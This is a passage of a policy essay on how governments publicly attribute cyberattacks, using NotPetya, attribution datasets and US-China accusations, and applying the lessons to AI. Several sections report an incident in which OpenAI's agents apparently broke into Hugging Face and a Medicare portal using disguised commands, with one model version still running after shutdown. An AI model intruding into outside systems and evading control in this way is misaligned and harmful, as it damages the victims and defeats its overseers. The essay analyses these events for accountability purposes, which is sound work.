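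OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the weights. It reported that it had shut down the affected family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Even with that control, OpenAI took nine days after the link to Hugging Face emerged to find every version. If someone had published the weights, a shutdown would not have affected downloaded copies, and naming the publisher would have served mainly to punish that release and discourage future ones.

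Acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence. A government that had to respond to the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 July would probably have looked for a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Early responses should therefore be reversible, and preferably not depend on knowing the culprit. The FBI's request after the Binance theft is a good example, because exchanges had reason to block stolen money whoever had taken it. A cloud provider could also preserve the records of a suspicious training run and pause it before anyone knew who was behind the customer's account.

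## How governments accuse a state together

Governments often accuse another state as a group, even though agreeing on a text takes time. In a joint attribution, several governments name the same culprit in coordinated statements. When six governments issued statements about the NotPetya malware in February 2018, they did not all accuse the same party or give the same grounds.

### The damage

NotPetya started spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to MeDoc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. According to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, the malware's makers apparently wanted it to spread only within internal networks, but those of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine crossed borders. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, including the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl, which went offline.

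The malware demanded a ransom, but the attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, said victims had no way to recover their data, even if they paid.

Minárik puts the estimated worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In Pennsylvania, the hospital group Heritage Valley lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, which the U.S. Department of Justice later called a threat to public health.

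### Six statements

The UK was the first to accuse Russia, on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* separates two judgements. The NCSC assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The government judged that the Kremlin was responsible, citing this high-confidence assessment and "the broader context", which it did not explain. The second judgement goes further, because evidence that military hackers ran an operation doesn't show who approved it.

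Hours later the White House also blamed the Russian military and called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. It gave no evidence or confidence level, but promised "international consequences". Segal (2018) observed in *Cyber Week in Review* that none of the other governments promised consequences.

Denmark's defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, said the attack pointed directly to the Russian state and military, according to Motherboard. He credited intelligence agencies in Britain, Denmark and elsewhere with uncovering the Russian link, and said the attack should be compared with a military one (AP, *UK Blames Russian Military for 'Malicious' Cyberattack*, 2018). The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", which could include hackers outside the military.

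Canada was the most guarded. Its signals intelligence agency, CSE, assessed that "actors in Russia" had developed NotPetya (CSE, 2018). That phrase could describe a criminal gang in Moscow, and CSE didn't say who launched the attack. New Zealand's equivalent agency, GCSB, reported that its partners had blamed the Russian government and supported them in doing so (GCSB, *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*).

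| Government | Whom it blamed | Basis it gave |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The Russian military, and then the Kremlin | NCSC assessment and "broader context" |
| US | The Russian military | None |
| Denmark | The Russian state and military | Work by British, Danish and other agencies |
| Australia | Russian state-sponsored actors | Its own agencies' advice, and consultation with the US and UK |
| Canada | "Actors in Russia", for developing the malware | CSE's assessment |
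| New Zealand | The Russian government, according to its partners | Its partners' attribution |

These differences soon disappeared from the news. RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018) reported that the US, the UK and Canada had all accused the Kremlin, although CSE had not mentioned the Russian government. Canada was willing in principle to name a foreign state. In October 2018, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada identifies malicious cyber-activity by Russia* (2018) explicitly blamed the Russian military for a series of operations. CSE may have had weaker evidence about NotPetya, or the foreign ministry may have been freer than an intelligence agency to make a political accusation.

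### How much evidence the six governments added

The governments published almost nothing that an outsider could check. The NCSC mentioned "several indicators" of careful planning and technical skill, according to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). The agency's technical points supported the claim that NotPetya was built to destroy data, but not that Russians built it. Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's agency, told RNZ that partners had "credible intelligence", that the attack resembled earlier Russian ones, and that its target was Ukraine. The resemblance and the choice of target fit Russia, but also someone imitating Russia.

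SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* concluded that New Zealand had probably relied entirely on its partners. Australia relied on them at least partly. Even Canada's own assessment may have drawn on shared material, because Canada shares intelligence with the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. Counting the six statements as six separate findings therefore risks double counting, as it does with company reports that rely on the same server.

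An accusation is still somewhat more credible when more governments join it. Egloff argues in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that coalitions such as the NotPetya one make accusations based on secret evidence easier to believe. A government that has seen the evidence and found it weak can stay out, and one that signs will share the embarrassment if the accusation is wrong. But governments also sign out of loyalty to an ally, and the public can't tell how much of the evidence each government saw.

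### Denial, sanctions and charges

Russia denied the accusations. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called them part of a "Russophobic campaign", and the Russian embassy in London objected that the UK had not backed them with evidence (TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018)). That was largely true of what the UK had published. Russia also pointed out that NotPetya had hit Russian companies. SecurityWeek lists one of them, the oil company Rosneft, among the firms that lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Damage to Russian companies is poor evidence of innocence, since the malware spread well beyond its intended targets.

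When a reporter asked what the promised consequences would be, a US official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)). Sanctions followed on 15 March, four weeks after the accusation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* lists five entities and 19 people, but most were sanctioned for interfering in the election.

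The part that concerned NotPetya imposed fewer new sanctions and made a less direct accusation than it seemed to. The Treasury sanctioned the GRU and six people connected with it, but the GRU had been under US sanctions since December 2016, and four of the six people since the same year. It did not accuse any of the six of personal involvement in NotPetya, and it did not directly accuse the GRU either, writing that the Russian military, "of which the GRU is a part", was responsible.

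The European Union did not impose sanctions until 30 July 2020, when it froze the assets of six people and three entities and banned the people from travelling, over NotPetya and three other operations or attempted operations. EEAS's *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020) describes these as the first sanctions of their kind. The sanctions covered people attached to the GRU, but the EU insisted that punishing them was different from holding Russia responsible. CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, from NATO's cyber defence research centre, explains that this distinction let the EU impose a penalty and still keep up a dialogue with Moscow.

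In October 2020 the US charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. According to the Justice Department, four of them developed parts of NotPetya, which cost Heritage Valley, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express and a large pharmaceutical company a combined total of nearly $1 billion. Prosecutors thanked Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain's intelligence services for their help, along with Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. The US, which had earlier blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, was now naming the people it believed had written the code, though no court has tested the charges.

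### Deciding whether to go public

Egloff distinguishes "sense-making", in which a government works out what happened, from "meaning-making", in which it tries to influence how others see the event. A public accusation is meaning-making, so certainty about the culprit isn't enough reason to make one. In a 2021 article, *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Max Smeets set out a framework for the decision. They argue that going public should never be automatic, and that a government should understand the operation and the attacker well and consider the geopolitical situation, its allies' positions and the law.

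The framework doesn't produce a score, and two governments with the same evidence could reasonably reach different decisions about whether to accuse. In their study of 164 official attributions, Rupp and Paulus write that an accusation can condemn an act, deter others and warn potential victims. But it can also end an agency's access to the attacker's systems, provoke retaliation, affect whether victims can claim on their insurance, and damage the accuser's credibility if it is wrong. A government that prefers not to accuse publicly can summon an ambassador or expel diplomats without saying why.

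Most of these considerations favoured going public about NotPetya. The damage was enormous and already public, companies in several allied countries had suffered it, and nobody had to reveal a secret breach to make the accusation. The case for going public is weaker when a spy has entered one ministry's network and the victim is still watching the intruder.

### Agreeing on an accusation

A government that decides to accuse a state publicly must also decide whether to share the raw intelligence, a summary or only its conclusion with its partners. Rupp and Paulus found three ways other governments then take part. They can join a coordinated attribution, support another state's accusation with or without their own assessment, or endorse it afterwards. Australia assessed the NotPetya attack with its partners' help, while New Zealand supported the accusation without claiming findings of its own.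 In recent years, governments have mostly used joint statements or technical advisories.

Governments issuing a joint statement must agree on any confidence level it gives. If one government thinks Russia was almost certainly responsible and another thinks this is only likely, they can publish the weaker wording, issue separate statements or leave the level out. Rupp and Paulus found that only a few attributions gave a level of confidence or likelihood, though they don't say how often disagreement was the reason. In October 2018, the UK government repeated its NotPetya wording and gave a likelihood and a confidence level for individual GRU attacks, which is easier for one government than for a coalition.

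The partners must also decide how precisely to name the culprit. The study distinguishes seven levels of precision, from naming individuals who work for a state body to naming only a hacking group, without mentioning a state. A more precise accusation is harder to deny and demonstrates the accuser's skill, and naming a person allows an arrest warrant. But precision also invites demands for proof. If members of a coalition disagree, they can choose different levels, as governments did after the NotPetya cyberattack, but this meant Russia could answer the weakest accusation.

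The timing of a joint accusation depends on each country's internal procedure. The US codified its process for responding to major cyber incidents in 2016, Australia disclosed its attribution process in 2018, and Estonia set up an inter-agency group in 2019. In the EU, all member states had to agree before the Council could impose the 2020 sanctions. Governments must also decide whether to use a foreign minister's statement, a technical advisory, criminal charges or sanctions. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends combining them for serious cases, because a minister can explain why an act was unacceptable while an advisory can give the technical details.

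Governments have divided the work of accusation differently in recent cases. In May 2025 the Czech government said with a high degree of certainty that APT31, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, was responsible for an intrusion at its foreign ministry. The Czech government made the finding, and the EU and NATO added political support by expressing solidarity. That August, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory about Chinese spying on telecommunications networks. It named three Chinese companies that allegedly served the state's intelligence services, and gave defenders technical details to search for.

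In July 2026, the UK and the EU accused Russia's Centre 16 of the Polish energy attack and announced sanctions the same day. In 2018, the US had waited four weeks after accusing Russia over NotPetya before it announced sanctions. But the UK had published a confidence level with its NotPetya accusation, and neither it nor the EU did so in 2026, so outsiders had less information for judging the accusation.

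### State responsibility and the UN norm

A political accusation can be true without establishing that a state broke the law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. If GRU officers launched NotPetya, the attack is easy to attribute to Russia, since a state is legally responsible for its own military. The UK's additional judgement about the Kremlin mattered politically but was not legally necessary. Conduct by "state sponsored actors", Australia's looser term, might not be legally attributable to the state.

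The February 2018 statements fell short mainly on the second condition. The UK said that the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, and the US called it reckless, but neither identified a rule of international law that Russia had broken. Georgia was more explicit when it accused Russia of later intrusions and called them a violation of its sovereignty. Egloff thinks such statements could gradually help build customary law, because they show which acts states regard as illegal.

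Governments that choose a mild enough response can avoid the question of whether the other state broke international law. Expelling diplomats, for example, is retorsion, an unfriendly act that is lawful even if the other state did nothing wrong. CCDCOE considers the EU's sanctions to be retorsion too. A countermeasure, by contrast, would normally be illegal, and is lawful only as a response to another state's wrongful act.

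In 2015, UN members agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should consider "all relevant information" after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The better-known line, that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated", comes from a separate discussion of international law in the UN report that contains the norms. That line doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it.

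On a strict reading, the NotPetya accusers did not substantiate their accusation, because the public could check almost nothing. They could reply that they had substantiated it to one another. That is reasonable between allies, but it gives Russia nothing to answer and a neutral country no reason to believe the accusation. EU Cyber Direct suggests some middle ground, such as describing the kinds of sources, releasing technical indicators and stating a confidence level. The UK stated its confidence level in 2018.

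### Whether accusations change behaviour

US sanctions imposed six months before NotPetya spread did not stop the GRU from launching it. Public naming does not seem to have stopped Unit 74455 either. The 2020 indictment alleges that in April 2018, two months after the joint accusation, its officers targeted the investigators of the Novichok poisoning in Britain, and that they defaced Georgian websites in 2019.

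The accusation might still have slowed them down. The Justice Department groups the alleged operations, which ran from November 2015 to October 2019, into seven campaigns. Five belong to the 27 months up to February 2018, and two fall wholly or partly in the 20 months after it. If naming had no effect and the seven had fallen at random over the 47 months, the expected number in the later period would be:

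7 × 20/47 ≈ 3

The chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 37%, so the drop is no evidence of an effect. The list is also a poor measure of the unit's activity, because prosecutors include only the operations they can prove and would have had less time to investigate the recent ones.

The later operations were also much less destructive than NotPetya. The accusation may have deterred Russia, but if NotPetya spread further than its makers intended, they had their own reasons not to repeat it. The accusation did not deter Russia in wartime. Denmark blamed Russia again in the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*, this time for the attack on the Viasat network on the day of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

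A fair test of whether accusations prevent attacks would compare similar attackers that governments had and had not named. Even this comparison could mislead, because governments don't choose whom to name at random. They might name the most active groups, which would keep attacking more often than the others even if the accusations had some effect. Researchers also couldn't count the attacks that an accusation prevented. CCDCOE was therefore right to say in 2020 that the EU sanctions had yet to prove their worth.

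But deterring the culprit may be the wrong standard for judging an accusation. Egloff accepts that some states don't mind exposure and that some may even welcome it. *A sliding scale of secrecy* applies a similar idea to the cyberattacks between Iran and Israel in 2020 and 2021, arguing that attackers as well as defenders may choose publicity. Egloff expects accusations to have more influence on states that dislike exposure and on allies that are still writing their own rules.

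The best-supported benefit is practical. When an agency publishes details of an attacker's tools, the attacker has to find out how they leaked and build new ones. Egloff also reports the NSA's finding that defenders fix a vulnerability faster when the NSA names the adversary exploiting it. Both effects need technical detail, which the NotPetya statements mostly lacked.

### What a coalition on AI would lack

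Much of this procedure would work for a dangerous AI project. Governments could share satellite images, chip purchase records and intercepted messages under existing intelligence agreements. They could also judge a company's role separately from its government's, as the UK did with the Russian military and the Kremlin. A coalition might state that a company almost certainly trained a certain model and that its government probably knew. Each member should say whether it examined the evidence itself or relied on partners.

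No international rule yet defines which AI training runs or model releases are wrongful, whereas the governments that accused Russia all agreed that wrecking hospitals' and shipping companies' computers was wrong. If an AI agent breaks into the computers of another country's hospitals, governments can treat it as an intrusion, but a large training run that has harmed nobody may be legal. A coalition could establish exactly who was responsible for such a run and still have no breach to allege. It could respond with lawful measures such as restricting chip sales, but the accused state would call this economic rivalry.

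The dispute over distillation has already followed this pattern. China's commerce ministry mainly disputed whether the conduct was an offence, so more evidence about the accounts would not have answered its objection.

The likely accusers would also be open to a charge of hypocrisy. The US has some of the best intelligence for such a case, and its companies train many of the most powerful models. NotPetya's accusers had a similar problem, since the malware used an exploit that the NSA had developed, but they condemned Russia's use of it, not the possession of such tools. If a coalition objected to a training run, it would be condemning the development of a capability that its own members were also developing.

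Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing on a rule that they would enforce against their own companies. A ban on concealing training runs above a certain size would be easier to define than a ban on training dangerous models, because inspectors would not have to predict what a model could do. Governments could also invite countries without leading AI developers to join. But as New Zealand's role in the NotPetya case illustrates, a country that can only repeat its partners' conclusion adds little independent confirmation. New members would need their own experts, access to the underlying evidence, and the freedom to refuse to sign.

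## Who is named and who is not

Governments that accuse other states of cyberattacks keep naming the same four. The US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 47 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2025 that the US government has attributed to states. It attributed 16 of them to China, 14 to Russia, 11 to Iran and the remaining 6 to North Korea.

A second list covers criminals who acted for personal gain, and it includes people in friendly countries. One of them, in Australia, stole hacking tools that intelligence agencies used and sold them to the Russian government. The United States will prosecute people who live in allied countries, but neither list includes a case in which it accused an allied government.

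### What the datasets count

Broader collections show nearly the same concentration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* links 34 countries to publicly known operations since 2005, but the same four account for 77% of the operations. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), a paper for NATO's cyber defence research centre, puts the share at 75%. The *Attribution Tracker* from EuRepoC, a European research project, counts accusations instead of operations and reports that most are against these four countries.

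| Dataset | What it covers | Share of the four states | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | State-sponsored operations since 2005 | 77% | Favours victims and reports in English-speaking countries |
| Derian-Toth and colleagues | State-sponsored operations, 2015 to 2020 | 75% | Takes its cases from the Council's tracker |
| Congressional Research Service | Campaigns against US targets, 2012 to 2025 | 100% | Uses only US government sources |
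| EuRepoC | Accusations by anyone since 2022 | A majority | Counts each accuser separately, so a busy company weighs heavily |

The first two percentages agree largely because they come from the same data.

Most accusations that EuRepoC records come from democracies, and American companies and agencies make more than those of any other country. Within the European Union, Slovakia leads because one large security company (presumably ESET) is based there. A country's total may therefore reflect its security industry more than its government. Derian-Toth and colleagues found that private organisations alone made 65% of attributions, governments alone made 25%, and both made the remaining 10%.

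The choice of sources also affects who is named. The Modern War Institute announced a dataset of 433 incidents that contains more American operations than earlier collections. Its researchers looked for American operations in the same public sources they used for every other country, and did not require that a government had made the accusation.

### A sixfold difference that does not exist

Suppose that states A and B each run 100 operations in a year. Victims or security companies discover 80 of A's operations and 40 of B's. Investigators work out who was responsible for three-quarters of the discovered operations in A's case and half in B's. They publish every finding against A, but only half of those against B:

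State A: 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 60

State B: 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10

A and B are equally active, but A's operations were twice as likely to be discovered, one and a half times as likely to be attributed once discovered, and twice as likely to be published once attributed. These moderate differences multiply, so A appears six times as active as B in the public record.

The same arithmetic distorts trends. If the share of B's operations that reach the public rises from 10% to 20%, B will seem to have doubled its activity. When the Council launched its tracker, Segal wrote in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that it was hard to tell whether attacks were increasing or companies and governments were identifying more of them. The tracker linked 16 countries to operations then and links 34 now. Some of the added countries may have started hacking recently, while others may have been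 doing it unnoticed for years.

Researchers could estimate the hidden total if they had two independent lists. Suppose that newspapers and security companies publish 10 of B's operations, a defector later reveals 20, and two operations appear on both lists. The published list then contains a tenth of the operations that the defector knew about. If it also contains a tenth of all the others, the total is:

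10 × 20 ÷ 2 = 100

Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate the number of cyber operations from the overlap between two lists of cases, but the estimate would be too low if the same spectacular cases tended to appear on both. Comparing existing trackers would be even less informative, since they copy from one another.

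### Why these four

Some of the difference in who is named reflects real differences in behavior. Few governments would shut down a hospital or rob a bank through its computers, and North Korea has done both. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that more than 69% of the operations EuRepoC attributed to Russian actors in 2025 included some kind of disruption, up from 55% the year before.

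But disruption is also easier to see than spying. In April 2025, for example, hackers linked to Russia opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours. Chinese groups work more quietly. EuRepoC recorded only 34 Chinese operations in 2025, four of them against EU members. Rottinger and colleagues think the true number of victims is much higher, partly because companies often describe one Chinese campaign against many unnamed organisations around the world, which EuRepoC records as a single operation. They also think China may be holding back in Europe. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right, though a European government would want to respond to them very differently.

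Diplomacy also affects who is named. Even against Russia, European governments often act alone. In December 2025, nine EU members joined an advisory that linked two supposedly independent hacking groups to the Russian state. Denmark did not join, but accused both groups on its own nine days later. EuRepoC found no joint attribution that year for a specific incident in the EU.

Accusing a friendly government would presumably do the accuser more harm, because the accuser may depend on it for intelligence, trade or military bases. There is little good evidence of this, partly because such accusations are so rare. Derian-Toth and colleagues offer the example of Citizen Lab, a Canadian university research group that linked spyware on a dissident's phone to Saudi Arabia. They write that Saudi Arabia retaliated with threats and a hostile social media campaign against Canada. However, the newspaper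 articles they cite for that campaign date from August 2018, before Citizen Lab published its finding on 1 October, so the campaign must have had another cause.

The need to protect sources also discourages governments from naming allies, because exposing an ally's operation might reveal that they spy on that ally. And intelligence agencies spy mostly on rivals, so they probably know more about what rivals do.

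### What security companies leave out

Commercial interest is the best-documented cause of selectivity. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 made such attacks their main subject.

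The companies and the research centres also named different culprits. Of the companies' 40 attributions of attacks on civil society to a state, 35 (88%) were to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others: three each to Ethiopia and Mexico, and one each to Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these seven governments are partners of the United States.

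Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that the gap exists because free public reports are mostly advertisements for paid services, so companies prefer to cover unusual techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. A small charity can't afford the services, and an attacker can often get into its email with an ordinary phishing message that wouldn't impress potential customers.

APT28, which the US has linked to Russian military intelligence, is a good test because the attacker stays the same and only the victims differ. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society and 24% to governments. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. Companies therefore overlooked many victims even when they watched the attacker closely.

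The study doesn't show how large the hidden part is. Independent centres are also biased, because they look for attacks on civil society, and their 17 attributed campaigns are a small sample. Deibert has also co-written Citizen Lab reports. The researchers say they are not claiming that independent reporting is more representative. But the comparison does show that companies missed or ignored attacks by other states, so any dataset built from company reports will have the same gap.

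### China's accusations and the American ones

States that are often accused have started making accusations themselves. China began in 2020, according to Rupp and Paulus, and later alleged that the NSA had broken into a Chinese military research university. In June 2023, Russia's FSB accused the NSA of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats.

China has also answered an American accusation with one of its own. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into American infrastructure to prepare to disrupt it if ordered to. In reports later that year, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang, and that American agencies and companies had invented the Chinese link to get money from Congress. This fits poorly with the behaviour the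 agencies described, because a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to its victims to get paid, and these intruders tried to stay hidden.

In April 2025 the same centre reported on attacks during the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin, China, that February. It traced 63.24% of them to the United States, according to the Global Times' *External forces attack China's critical network infrastructure during 9th Asian Winter Games* (2025). The figure is precise but weak evidence of American responsibility, because it shows only where the machines were located.

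Twelve days later, Harbin's police named three people as NSA operatives behind the attacks. Earlier Chinese accusations had not named individuals, and China usually gives no technical details, according to The Record. Fortune (2025) noted that the police did not explain how they had got the names. The accusation came as the two countries were entering a trade war, according to DW's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025).

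The timing doesn't make the accusation false. The NSA does spy on China, and Americans would hardly dismiss a US indictment because it came out during a tariff dispute. An indictment at least describes what each defendant allegedly did. But a Chinese reader who can't inspect the evidence behind either country's accusation has some reason to see the two as the same kind of thing.

*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) brings together researchers from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Chen Dongxiao, the Shanghai institutes' president, writes that the two countries disagree about where the dispute comes from, who is accountable and how to settle it. One chapter argues on legal grounds against "ill-substantiated" attribution, which is also Beijing's usual complaint. Washington mostly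 treats the intrusions as the problem and accusations as a way to deter them. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, accepts part of each view, since he wants both countries to address the causes of public attribution as well as its unwelcome effects.

A chapter on lessons from the sea concedes to the Chinese side that American attributions are inconsistent in their timing, wording, channel and consequences, and warns that this can make them look politically motivated. It suggests a remedy modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the US and the Soviet Union signed after their ships and aircraft had repeatedly harassed and hit each other. The agreement required advance notice of dangerous activities, gave naval attachés a private channel for complaints and set up a yearly review. Officials could use a similar channel to sort out accidents and unauthorised acts before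 anyone made a public accusation.

The comparison works better for accidents than for espionage. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, whereas a government that steals secrets wants to keep stealing them. Private complaints also don't warn other victims.

### Can a selective accusation be fair?

Defenders of selective attribution usually argue that an accusation can be true even if the accuser ignores others who did the same thing. Governments can't investigate everything, and they may have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, accepts that politics may largely decide whether a government publishes an attribution, but argues that legal standards should govern the ones it does publish.

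A calculation supports this defence up to a point. Suppose that investigators would find against 80% of guilty states and, by mistake, 4% of innocent ones. A guilty state is then 20 times more likely than an innocent one to have a finding made against it. If the government publishes only a quarter of its findings against allies, the rates of published findings for allies fall to 20% and 1%, but the ratio is still 20. Accusations against rivals are therefore as reliable as those against allies, although there are more of them.

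That holds only if the government demands the same evidence against rivals and allies. If it accuses rivals on thin evidence and allies only when it is certain, its accusations against rivals are less reliable, and outsiders can't tell which kind of selectivity they are seeing. They also learn nothing when it doesn't accuse a country, whereas the lack of an accusation from a government that names friends and enemies alike is some evidence of good behaviour.

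Selectivity also weakens rules. If governments condemn attacks on power grids only when rivals carry them out, other states will conclude that those governments object to their rivals rather than to such attacks. I find the defence of selectivity convincing for a single accusation backed by good evidence, but not for a policy meant to establish a norm.

### If the model had been Chinese

In August 2026, after OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why US prosecutors were not charging the company under the main American anti-hacking law. If a Chinese company's model had done it, he wrote, "This would be an international crisis." He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped onto other people's computers. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct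 looked more like recklessness.

Schneier is probably right about the reaction, but some of the difference would be reasonable. American authorities can demand records from an American company and question its staff, so they have less need to accuse it in public. They would have no such power over a Chinese company, and would have to consider whether its government had ordered the attack. OpenAI also came forward within days, so a fair comparison would be with a Chinese company that did the same and let outsiders investigate.

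The Medicare breach is a better test because an American company's agent broke into another government's system. Australia's prime minister publicly criticised OpenAI, so an ally was willing to name an American company. But OpenAI had already admitted the breach, and his reported complaints were about the company, not the US government. If a Chinese company's agent had entered the same portal, officials would surely have asked what the Chinese government knew.

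National labels fit the Hugging Face case badly. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) observed that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence. Hugging Face used open-weight models, particularly Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to decode most of the agent's disguised commands. Weeks later, US agencies named Zhipu among the companies they accused of distilling American models.

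### When the accuser is in the race

A government that accuses another of hacking usually gains little commercially from being believed. In AI, the accuser's companies may be competing with the accused, so an accusation can work as trade policy whether or not anyone intended it to. The distillation accusations are therefore open to the suspicion of a commercial motive, even if every detail in them is correct.

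The same interest discourages a government from exposing its own developers. An official who reports that a leading domestic lab lost control of a model may slow the country's best hope of staying ahead. The US government has still intervened with domestic labs at times. According to an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 over an alleged way around its safeguards and pressed OpenAI to hold back a model until it was sure of that model's safeguards. But a government can restrict a product without publicly establishing who was to blame for an incident.

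The worst result may be that other countries ignore a true warning. Suppose neutral governments see a 10% chance that a company is running a dangerous covert project. If they believe the accuser has the rates given above, accusing 80% of guilty companies and 4% of innocent ones, its accusation multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 69%. If they instead think it would accuse 40% of innocent rivals, the same accusation only doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 18%. The accuser's evidence could be identical in both cases, but in the second case, few governments would join an inspection or cut off the company's chip supply.

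### Criteria fixed in advance

The most useful safeguard would be to decide what conduct deserves a public finding before knowing who is responsible. A government could commit to publishing a finding whenever an AI agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, or whenever a developer conceals a serious incident from its victims. It would apply the rule to domestic companies first, since it can get their records. OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would both have met the first criterion. An accusation against a Chinese developer for the same conduct would then be much harder to dismiss as rivalry.

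The agency that makes the findings should be separate from the one that promotes domestic AI or negotiates trade. Its analysts could also review some evidence without knowing the developer's nationality. A colleague could remove company names, languages and server locations from an agent's logs before the analysts judge whether the conduct met the criteria. This would work for judging how serious an incident was, but not for deciding who caused it, because that decision often depends on the removed details.

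The agency would have to keep some findings secret, but it could still publish how many. If it announced that it had attributed 20 incidents, 12 of them to domestic developers, and had withheld eight findings to protect sources, readers could see how selective it had been in what it published. They still wouldn't know how many incidents nobody had noticed. To find those, governments could fund independent researchers who, like Citizen Lab, look for victims who can't pay a security company.

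Accusers should also make their evidence easy for the other side to read. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion published their August reports in Chinese and English, so Chinese specialists could check an American company's account of its own failure. A government that accuses a Chinese company could likewise publish its evidence in Chinese so that those specialists can check it.

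A determined government could still bend its own rules by defining the criteria so narrowly that only foreign conduct met them. For example, it could punish the misuse of another company's model but not a company's loss of control over its own. Experts from countries without leading AI companies could help write the criteria, then compare each year's incidents with the published findings and ask why some were missing.

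## Whether large training runs are easier to trace than intrusions

Frontier training should be far easier to attribute than hacking because it requires more physical infrastructure. An intruder may leave little behind except log entries, while a developer training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs tens of thousands of chips, along with electricity, cooling equipment, buildings and repair staff. Outside experts can also check an accusation more easily when the evidence is a building that satellites can photograph. But an investigator has to establish separately whether a facility exists, who owns it, who uses it and what they are training there, and the physical evidence gets weaker with each step.

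### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most of them need cooling equipment outdoors, usually on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, measures this equipment on satellite images to estimate how much computing power a site holds. The steps come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

1. Find the site through news reports, permits or a search of recent images. Large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
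2. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure them.
3. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Calculate the IT power, which is the power that reaches the computers: capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
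5. Divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server. Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

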